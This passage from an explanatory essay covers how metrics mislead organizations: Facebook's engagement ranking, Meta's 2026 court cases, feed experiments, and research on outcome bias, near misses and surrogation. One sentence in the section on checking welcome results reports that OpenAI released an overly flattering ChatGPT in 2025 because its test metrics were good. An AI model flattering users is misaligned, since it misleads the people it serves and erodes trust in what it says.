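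Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticizes the Washington Post article for implying that Facebook deliberately favoured anger. All five reactions, including "love", had the same weight at first, so a post about a wedding got the same boost per click as one that made people furious. The criticism is fair, and it makes the case a better example of how a metric can go wrong, because the formula could promote posts that angered people even if nobody at Facebook wanted more anger.

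### Facebook's defence, and a feed with almost no ranking

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. But the company's researchers had made a narrower claim in their memos, that the formula rewarded hostile posts, which could be true even in a society that was already divided. Backstrom came closer to addressing this claim when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had a team to deal with this.

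A better argument for ranking comes from a test in February 2018, when a Facebook researcher turned off nearly all ranking for 0.05% of users (Kantrowitz, 2021, *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, Big Technology). According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm*, those users hid 50% more posts, commented and shared less, and saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. MSI fell by 20%.

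Hiding a post is a fairly good sign that someone didn't want to see it, so ranking was probably keeping a lot of material people disliked out of their feeds. Measures of harmful content also got much worse with ranking mostly off, even though the researcher had left on the first layer of the algorithm, which deals with such content. These results are evidence against blaming the trouble on ranking in general. They don't show that the MSI weights were a good choice, because the test compared ranking with almost no ranking. A third group, with less weight on comments and reshares, would have been needed to show whether a different ranking was better still.

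People in the test whose feeds were not ranked spent more time scrolling in search of something interesting and saw more advertisements, so Facebook earned more from them. If the company had judged the feed only by short-term advertising revenue, it would have chosen the unranked feed, which people liked less. It kept ranking, perhaps because it expected annoyed users to leave eventually. Sessions were already falling when the researcher wrote up the test.

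In a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", a Facebook employee answered "Probably". *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* quotes the employee as calling the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", because people used Facebook less as soon as ranking was turned off. But the employee also suspected that ranking did a slower kind of harm. When software hides the posts of people you hardly know, accepting them as friends has no downside. Friend lists then fill with near-strangers, and people stop sharing anything personal. A test lasting a few weeks would show the benefit of ranking but miss this harm, since participants' friend lists would hardly change. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the employee seems to have offered the idea more as an argument than as a finding.

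### How far the documents can be trusted

The documents are good evidence of what people inside Facebook knew and when. If researchers warned about negative campaigning in April 2019, executives could not later claim that nobody had noticed. The documents are also fairly good evidence of how the company made decisions, although Stepanov's memo is her own account of what Zuckerberg told her.

The documents are much weaker evidence of how large the effects were. Journalists usually quote a sentence or two from a study and leave out the sample size and the margin of error. Some of the documents are also incomplete. Merrill and Oremus could not establish how Facebook used a 2019 tool for demoting posts that attracted a lot of anger, or whether it worked.

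The papers probably contain more bad news than a random sample of the company's research would, because Haugen chose what to copy and many of the people who wrote them worked on teams whose job was to find problems. Wells Fargo admitted the central facts of its case to the Department of Justice, whereas Facebook has mostly disputed what its documents mean. Outsiders can't rerun Facebook's tests, although some academics have since run their own experiments on people's feeds.

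### Project Mercury and the court cases

Most of the 2018 evidence concerns what people saw. In 2020 Meta's researchers came closer to measuring well-being in a study called Project Mercury, run with the survey company Nielsen. It became public in November 2025, when Reuters reported on court filings by school districts suing Meta and other companies. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project. The filings quote employees who thought the result was valid, while Meta's spokesman said the company had stopped because the method was flawed.

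One weakness of the study is that participants knew whether they had given up Facebook, and anyone who had read that social media is bad for you might have expected to feel better. The study also tested Facebook as a whole, so it can't show how much of any harm came from how the feed ranked posts.

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about the risks its platforms posed to young users' mental health and safety. The state had relied partly on the company's internal documents. The penalty was $375 million, which ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure* breaks down as 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each. Meta said it would appeal.

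In September 2026 a jury in a separate New Mexico case found 26 wilful lies in Facebook's statements about privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. On 21 October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Both juries were judging what Meta had told people, so their verdicts don't establish that its ranking formula caused any harm.

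A Los Angeles jury did have to decide about causes when Kaley, a 20-year-old woman, blamed Instagram, also owned by Meta, and YouTube for worsening her depression and other problems. On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million. The jurors were not unanimous, and they assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. The judge refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta filed notice of an appeal in July, as the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports.

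The verdict applies to one person and provides little evidence about ranking. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay.

The same law limited the second part of New Mexico's child-safety case. On 6 August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly to treat harm to young people. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* lists some of the changes he required, including monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications. But Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) explains that Biedscheid concluded he could not order any change to the algorithm because of federal law and the constitutional protection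 of free speech. Meta said it would appeal this ruling too.

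## Outside experiments on engagement-ranked feeds

Meta abandoned Project Mercury, its one-week test of how people fare without Facebook, but economists outside the company had already run a longer test. Outside researchers can't change a platform's ranking for everyone, so they pay people to leave, persuade the company to alter volunteers' feeds, or use browser software that rearranges posts before a user sees them. They measure outcomes the ranking doesn't optimize, such as users' mood and their feelings toward political opponents.

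### Paying people to leave Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,844 American Facebook users in autumn 2018 how much they would have to be paid to give up the site for four weeks, until just after the midterm elections. About 58% named a price below $102. The researchers paid a random selection of them $102 to deactivate their accounts and compared them with the others in this group. More than 90% of those paid complied, and more than 98% of the sample completed the final survey.

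Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other social media. They also reported being slightly happier and less depressed and anxious. Their well-being index rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

But the people who left knew less about the news, by 0.19 standard deviations. An index of their political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations, mainly because their views on policy became less divided. Their *affective polarization*, meaning how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other, did not change significantly.

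Allcott and colleagues found little evidence that Facebook was any better for people who regularly commented than for people who only scrolled, contrary to the research Zuckerberg had cited in favour of MSI. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if a scroller started commenting, but it doesn't support the idea that more comments mean happier users.

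Two later experiments used the same method. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarizes one that paid people $150 to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports one that paid French users €80 to leave Facebook during the 2022 presidential election. The table gives the effects of leaving Facebook in standard deviations, though the studies defined the outcomes slightly differently.

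| Experiment | Well-being or mood | News knowledge | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | +0.09 | -0.19 | -0.16 |
| United States, 2020 | +0.06 | -0.10 | -0.03, not significant |
| France, 2022 | +0.05 | -0.07 | About zero |

The effects on mood and knowledge go in the same direction across studies, though they are smaller in the later ones. Arceneaux and colleagues pooled the available experiments and estimated that leaving a platform raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, about the smallest change people would notice. The results for polarization are less consistent. In Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019, people who left Facebook during the week commemorating the Srebrenica genocide became more hostile to other ethnic groups, perhaps because they then talked mostly with members of their own group.

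### Why time and money may overstate Facebook's value

Economists often estimate the value of a free service from how long people use it or how much they would want to be paid to give it up. Both methods assume that people know how the service affects them. Someone who opens Facebook out of habit, or expects it to cheer her up when it usually doesn't, will spend more time there than is good for her and ask for too much money to leave. Allcott and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants expected 20 minutes on Facebook to improve their mood, but it made them feel worse.

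To measure this error, the researchers asked participants how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for a second month, once before the first month and again after it. Participants who had spent the first month off Facebook lowered their price by 13% relative to those who had stayed on. Several weeks after the experiment, the participants who had left were still using the Facebook app about 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group.

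This is evidence that time spent on Facebook overstates its benefit to users, but it doesn't show that there is no benefit. The median price users asked for to leave Facebook for the first month was $100. Even after a 13% reduction, Facebook would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year to its American users, and Allcott and colleagues think 13% may exaggerate the error. But people who leave alone miss whatever their friends are doing on Facebook, and the price they ask for reflects that. If a group of friends all left together, each might ask for less.

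### Changing the feed during the 2020 election

People who deactivate Facebook lose their friends' news as well as the ranking, so deactivation can't isolate the ranking's effect. During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics alter the feeds of consenting users. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a *chronological* feed, with the newest posts first, for three months.

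These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content as people with the usual feed, but over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Ranking by engagement thus seemed to make the feed less civil but more reliable. Neither change had a detectable effect on the users' political knowledge, affective polarization or policy divisions.

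A second experiment removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Iyer reports that participants saw less political news and less material from untrustworthy sources, but their polarization didn't change significantly either. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a third experiment, in which researchers showed 23,377 users about one-third less content from people and pages that shared their politics. The users encountered less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their political attitudes changed.

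These results count against the idea that a different feed would quickly calm people down. Removing reshares altogether had no measurable effect on attitudes, although Facebook's staff had hoped to reduce harm just by slowing them. Removing them did change what people saw, which was the staff's more immediate concern.

### The emergency changes

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out a problem with the chronological-feed experiment. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking, and their paper didn't report the changes.

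Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy items, the ranked feed would have contained about 59. Without the 24% reduction, the ranked feed would have contained about 78, so the difference between the feeds would have been 22% rather than 41%.

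That calculation is rough. The election fell almost halfway through the experiment, so the emergency changes can't have affected all of it equally, and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. But a large part of the apparent benefit of ranking may have come from measures that Meta later withdrew.

Michael Wagner, the research project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News. He had earlier called the studies rigorous but warned that Meta's influence over the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence.

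The dispute affects the findings about what people saw more than the findings about their attitudes. No one has shown that the emergency changes hid an effect on attitudes. But the finding of no effect now applies to a comparison with Facebook's ranking when the company was being most careful. The same limit applies to the experiment on like-minded sources, which ran on the same dates.

Turning off a ranking system may also fail to undo its earlier effects. In 2023, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues assigned 4,965 active users of X, formerly Twitter, to a chronological or a ranked feed for seven weeks. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that people who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved toward conservative positions. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, and neither switch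 changed affective polarization. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that earlier studies couldn't show whether the ranking had shaped people's views before the researchers turned it off. The experiment shows that ranking can change opinions in weeks, though a move to the right isn't a harm in itself.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

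In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with users' wishes. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the ranking selected for each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

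The table compares the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected with the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | -0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | -0.18 |

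Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the site. If the aim was to show people what they wanted, the metric diverged from the aim for political tweets, but not for tweets overall, because users slightly preferred the ranked selection. A company that surveyed users only about their whole feed would have missed the problem with political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then took each user's roughly 20 tweets and kept the ten she said she wanted most. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. It contained about as much hostility toward the reader's political opponents as Twitter's did. Users' stated wishes are a useful independent check on engagement, but a feed that followed them might still give people a one-sided view of politics. Engagement had determined about half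 of the available tweets, so a larger pool might have offered more civil tweets from the other side.

The audit recorded feelings only in the moment, so it can't show whether the bad ones lasted. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

### Five alternative rankings

Most of the 2020 experiments removed something from the feed, while newer studies try to design a better one. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension and a language model to rerank antidemocratic and hostile partisan posts for 1,256 people on X over ten days. People who saw less of this material rated the opposing party about two degrees warmer on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer". Seeing less of it did not reduce how much they liked or shared posts, according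 to Milli and colleagues.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual rankings or one of five alternatives:

- One moved posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved insults and outrage down.
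- A third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes, such as liberals taking a typically conservative position.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- The last added news from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. This gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth.

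Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, so one result just below the usual threshold for significance could easily be due to chance. But four of the five rankings were meant to reduce polarization, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect. The result also fits the 2020 deactivation experiment, in which the estimated fall of 0.031 could not be confidently distinguished from zero. A real effect of about this size would explain why some studies detect it and others don't.

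Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, while time on X rose by 19. A company that rejected any ranking for reducing engagement might adopt the new rankings on X and refuse them on Facebook. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being and news knowledge didn't change. So the new rankings did better on polarization but worse on users' experience, and measuring only engagement or only polarization would not have shown both effects.

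### One changed feed in an unchanged network

All these experiments changed the feeds of individual users, while their friends, politicians and newspapers carried on as before. A person with a chronological feed still saw posts that her friends had found through the usual ranking. As in Facebook's own A/B tests, political parties had no reason to change their posts. Stray and colleagues expect that polarization would fall more if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because people who write posts would have to adapt. That is plausible, but none of the experiments tested it.

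The experiments were also short compared with the years people had spent on these platforms. Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new feed in about three months, so six months should be long enough to measure a stable effect. Six months may be enough for readers' habits, but a political party could take several elections to change how it campaigns.

A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. If leaving Facebook improved the well-being of one person in 20 by a full standard deviation and did nothing for the other 19, the average gain would be 0.05 standard deviations. The participants were adults, so the experiments provide little evidence about the teenagers at the centre of the recent court cases.

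Even with these limits, the results make it hard to argue that engagement ranking is the main reason American adults dislike the other party. If it were, six weeks without Facebook should probably have made more difference. The results also weaken claims based on the correlation between heavy Facebook use and poor mental health. Allcott and colleagues calculated the effect that correlation would imply for their participants, and the effect they measured in the experiment was far smaller.

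The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that engagement ranking promotes hostile political posts. Milli and colleagues found this on Twitter, and people with Facebook's ranked feed saw more uncivil content than those without it. The experiments also don't contradict the Polish and Spanish parties that told Facebook its ranking had pushed them toward negative campaigning. Arceneaux and colleagues suggest that future studies should ask whole groups of friends to leave the platform together. To test what the parties said, researchers would need to go further and change the ranking for an entire electorate.

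## Studies of why organizations examine failures and accept successes

Facebook's data scientists studied why comments and likes fell in 2017, and outsiders asked about Wells Fargo's cross-sell ratio once its growth had slowed. People seldom ask such questions when numbers are rising. Psychologists and management researchers have offered several explanations, some of which treat this as a mistake and others as a sensible use of limited time.

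### Search that starts when results fall

Richard Cyert and James March gave the oldest of these explanations in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Managers can't look for improvements everywhere, so they set an aspiration level for each goal and start looking for problems when results fall below it. Cyert and March called this *problemistic search*. *Failure is an option* (2024) credits them with the stronger claim that firms learn mainly from their failures.

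An aspiration level usually depends on the firm's own past and on its competitors. Suppose a company's customer score has been 60 for years and then rises to 64, 68 and 72. Each year the managers set their aspiration halfway between last year's aspiration and last year's score, which gives 60, 62 and 65. The score therefore exceeds the aspiration by 4, 6 and then 7 points, and the longer the rise lasts, the less reason the managers have to look for problems. If the score stays at 72, the aspiration rises toward 72 but never exceeds it, so only a fall in the score would prompt them to look. A company that plans for growth every year has a stricter aspiration, so a slowdown can be enough to prompt a search.

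Henrich Greve tested the theory on American radio stations in 1998. Stations whose audience share was above the level they aspired to, judged by their own past and by similar stations, were less likely to make a risky change of format. In a 2003 study of Japanese shipbuilders, he found that companies spent more on research and development when their profits fell short. Both studies cover real firms making expensive choices, but Greve observed what the firms changed, not what they examined. A station that carefully reviewed its success and decided to carry on would look the same in his data as one that never reviewed it.

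Cyert and March also expected managers to look for solutions close to the symptom. When a metric falls, managers try to raise it and may never ask whether it still measures what they want. Facebook, for example, responded to a fall in comments with a formula that gave comments more weight.

### Judging decisions by their results

Besides problemistic search, which concerns when managers look for problems, *outcome bias* can affect how they judge a decision once they know how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave this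 decision an average rating of 0.85 when told the operation succeeded and -0.05 when told the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

The students might have suspected that a physician whose patient died had overlooked something. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing further to know. In one case a man took a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from -30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

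In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer from memory. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. This is a convincing replication, though it covers a single medical scenario.

Neither study included a group that didn't learn the outcome, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from people excusing a decision that worked and how much from people condemning one that failed. Only the first would explain why organizations accept successes too easily.

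Participants also disagreed about whether judging decisions by their outcomes was a mistake. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, although they showed the bias too. In the replication, most people thought outcomes should count. The 44 who leaned the other way still rated the successful decision higher (1.71 versus 0.96).

Judging decisions by their outcomes is often reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who doesn't know what a decision maker knew can learn something about that knowledge from the result. They also note that governments rarely set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. A board of directors usually knows much less than its managers, so it has good reason to look at results. But a metric can rise without advancing the goal, unlike a successful operation, which leaves the patient alive. A board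 that judges a decision by its metric can therefore misjudge both the result and the decision.

*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) compares how professional basketball coaches, who are experienced and have a lot of money at stake, respond to narrow wins and narrow losses. The two results give almost the same information about a team. In more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. They also made more changes after losses that everyone had expected. The economists estimated that these hasty changes made each team lose about one more game a season, according to BYU News' *moral victories might spare you losing again*.

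*Replication* (2023), a later study by other researchers, found the same jump in line-up changes from narrow wins to narrow losses. A coach who expects the owner to fire him after a run of defeats might change the line-up to show that he is doing something, even if he has not misjudged the team. From outside, this looks like outcome bias. Managers who answer to a board could have the same motive.

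### Near misses that feel like successes

A near miss is a good outcome that depended on luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that people in organizations count near misses as successes and feel safer after them. In one of their experiments, people decided whether to keep driving an imaginary Mars rover in dangerous weather. Everyone received the same data on how often such drives failed, but only some also read about earlier drives that had ended well. Those people were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to a difference between the risk people calculate and the risk they feel, since reading about the earlier drives made the danger feel smaller without changing the odds.

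Surviving a danger can be evidence that it is small if nobody knows the odds. Suppose a storm is equally likely to be a mild type that destroys a rover 5% of the time or a severe type that does so 40% of the time. Before any drive, the chance of losing the rover is 22.5%. After three safe drives through storms of the same type, the chance that they are mild rises to about 80%, and the chance of losing the rover on the next drive falls to about 12%. In the experiment, however, participants already knew the failure rate.

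How a near miss is described affects the lesson people take from it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about threats such as hurricanes and a storm approaching an oil rig. People took more risks after a near miss if they thought of it as a disaster that had not happened, but were more inclined to protect themselves if they thought of it as one that had almost happened. A metric usually records only that nothing went wrong, which favours the first interpretation.

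### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a long series of near misses in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage these rings, but engineers found that it had after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint, and there was a second ring behind it, so they accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they studied each case, again concluded that the joint was safe enough, and came to see damage that the original design did not allow for as normal.

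Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules and believed their own analyses, contrary to the popular story that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, still thought the reasoning was faulty. Some officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the gas had eroded the rings only a third of the way to the point of failure. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion was a sign of trouble and could not be used to infer safety.

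On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning, because the forecast was unusually cold. NASA managers questioned their evidence, and the company's own managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

The commission found that the people in that discussion had compared only the flights with damaged rings. Damage had occurred at temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit, so temperature did not seem to matter. Including the flights without damage would have changed that impression.

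| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with heat damage to the rings |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

Damage was rare in warm weather, but nobody could have seen this pattern without also studying the undamaged flights.

Outcome bias can affect how readers judge Vaughan's case. They know that the shuttle exploded, so each earlier decision to accept damage looks worse than it did at the time. NASA also tolerated many other anomalies that never hurt anyone, and it could not have flown if it had stopped for each of them. The case shows that tolerated deviations can become dangerous, but one disaster is not enough to estimate how often they do.

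NASA made a similar mistake 17 years later. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle *Atlantis*'s fuel tank and hit a booster. The mission succeeded and the shuttles kept flying. In January 2003 foam from the same part of the tank hit *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return to Earth. Within months, investigators went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business. The foam loss on *Atlantis* had not prompted an inquiry on that scale.

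### Less checking of welcome results

Wanting a result to be true may also make people check it less. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students what they said was a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each student put saliva on a paper strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. Some believed that a change meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they were ill. The strip never changed. Students hoping for a change waited longer before accepting the result, as Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts. Ditto and Lopez called this *motivated scepticism*.

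In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence from a series of cards containing mostly unflattering information, and could stop whenever they reached a conclusion. Decision Science News reports that those who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something good, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. The second group got the answer they wanted by stopping early, without distorting any card.

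The same habit appears in politics. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) gave people arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants looked for flaws in the arguments they disagreed with and accepted those they agreed with uncritically.

Some researchers reply that examining surprising information more closely is rational. A student who feels well has good reason to doubt a test strip that indicates she is ill. This explains the cards less well, because liking somebody is hardly evidence of his intelligence. For a manager whose plan predicted a rise, the two explanations are hard to separate, because she both wanted and expected the rise. But if she checks results because they surprise her, she should check a rise far above the plan as closely as a fall.

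Organizations can also give favorable metrics more weight than people's doubts. In 2025, OpenAI released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT because its test metrics were good, even though some testers had doubts about it. It is not known whether wishful thinking contributed to that decision.

### Managers who treat the measure as the aim

All these explanations depend on the manager knowing the difference between her metric and her aim. With surrogation, she no longer sees that difference, so when the score rises, she sees no reason to check whether she is achieving the aim.

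Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments and found that people were more likely to treat a measure as if it were the strategy behind it when their pay depended on that one measure than when it depended on several measures of the same strategy. The paper builds on an idea from the psychology of judgment, that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one in its place. For example, they may ask whether a satisfaction score went up instead of whether customers are satisfied. People who have two scores that sometimes move in different directions are presumably less likely to forget that neither is the goal.

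Pay seems to make surrogation worse, but surrogation can occur without it. *Surrogation*, a later study, found that managers surrogated when a measure was present even if no money was attached to it, and that doing so took less mental effort than keeping the measure and the aim separate. An employer who abolished bonuses but kept the measures might therefore still see surrogation.

*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* recorded brain activity while people read phrases describing either measures or strategies. The difference in activity resembled the difference between concrete and abstract words, which fits the idea that measures are easier to think about than strategies. But the scans are only weak evidence about surrogation, because people can find one thing easier to think about than another without confusing the two. For example,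 a map is easier to think about than a country, but people don't usually mistake one for the other.

### What organizations learn from failure and success

If organizations study only their failures, they should learn more from them than from their successes. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai looked for this difference in the space industry, where failures are expensive and hard to hide. *Failing to Learn?* (2010) relates each organization's chance of a successful launch to its earlier successes and failures. Organizations learned more from failures, and they retained what they learned from them longer. Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success, according to CU Denver, where Desai worked.

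*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on the usual statistical method in this field, and lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that use a version of it. The method predicts the next result from the running totals of successes and failures. Suppose launches fail at random, so nobody learns anything, and a researcher groups them by the number of earlier failures. Each failure moves the next launch into a new group. Nearly every group is therefore a run of successes that ends in a failure, so successes appear to make failure more likely. When the paper tested the method on random data, the method produced strong but spurious evidence of learning from failure.

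The paper then examined more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States. The usual method again suggested that hospitals learned from deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data. A safer method, which looked at what happened after each death, found that if a patient had died within a day of the operation, the next patient at the same centre was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day, compared with an average risk of about 1.2%. Deaths further back made little difference. The estimates are imprecise, and results from transplant centres may not apply to rocket companies. The paper doesn't claim to refute the earlier studies, some of which used additional controls, but their results are much less secure than they looked.

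Organizations also learn little from many of their failures. The paper quotes Amy Edmondson, a management researcher who asked executives how many of their organizations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but they said 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. Staff who expect blame have a reason to hide what went wrong. So a fall in a metric may attract attention without helping anyone understand it, especially if the organization is looking for someone to blame.

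In a 2005 study, Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi tested whether reviewing successes helps. Israeli soldiers did a series of navigation exercises and discussed them after each day's training. One group reviewed only what had gone wrong, while the other also reviewed what had gone right and improved more. At the start, both groups understood their failures in more detail than their successes, which suggests that people don't analyse success much unless asked to.

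This study supports the claim that successes contain useful lessons better than the launch records do, because the researchers controlled what each group reviewed. But it was a quasi-experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Soldiers in a navigation exercise also find out whether they reached the right place, while a sales team reviewing a good quarter may know only that its metric rose.

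### Whether it is efficient to review only failures

Reviews take time, so it makes sense to do them where problems are most common. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, of which 10 fail and 90 succeed according to their metrics. A hidden fault exists in 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes, and a review always finds it.

| Projects | Number | Hidden faults | Faults found per review |
|---|---|---|---|
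| Failed | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Succeeded | 90 | 9 | 0.1 |

Reviewing a failure is eight times as productive as reviewing a success. If the company can do only ten reviews, and every fault does the same damage, it should use all ten to review failures.

But the company would then miss nine of the 17 faults, and those nine are in the projects it is most likely to expand. Suppose it closes the failed projects and copies each successful one, faults included, to ten new sites. Reviewing a successful project before the expansion has a 10% chance of preventing ten faulty copies, or an average of one per review. Reviewing a failed project finds an average of 0.8 faults, but the company is closing that project anyway, so the review is useful only for lessons it can apply elsewhere. Those lessons may be very valuable, but the number of faults found per review doesn't measure their value.

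Gaming further weakens the case for reviewing only failures. If the managers of four failed projects with faults manipulate their metrics so that the projects appear to succeed, only six projects still look like failures, and four of those have faults. Reviewing only those six would miss 13 of the 17 faults.

The defence also depends on the figure of 10%, which a company that never reviews a success cannot know. If the true figure were 40%, there would be 36 faults among the successes and only eight among the failures, but the company would see the same ten failures either way. Reviewing every success would still be wasteful in most companies, but a company that reviews none cannot tell whether its policy is efficient.

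### From experiments to boards

The evidence is strongest for outcome bias, because the medical experiment and the basketball study both replicated. The near-miss experiments come largely from one small group of researchers. Laboratory studies can isolate an effect, but their participants are usually students or online volunteers who read a short description and have nothing at stake.

Board directors might make fewer of these mistakes than those volunteers did, because they have more experience, can ask for an audit and can discuss a decision for weeks. Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that outcome bias is weaker among more senior people. But directors depend on managers for their information and may have approved the strategy that the rising metric appears to confirm, which could make the mistakes worse. The basketball coaches had years of experience and a new result every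 few days, and they still overreacted to narrow defeats.

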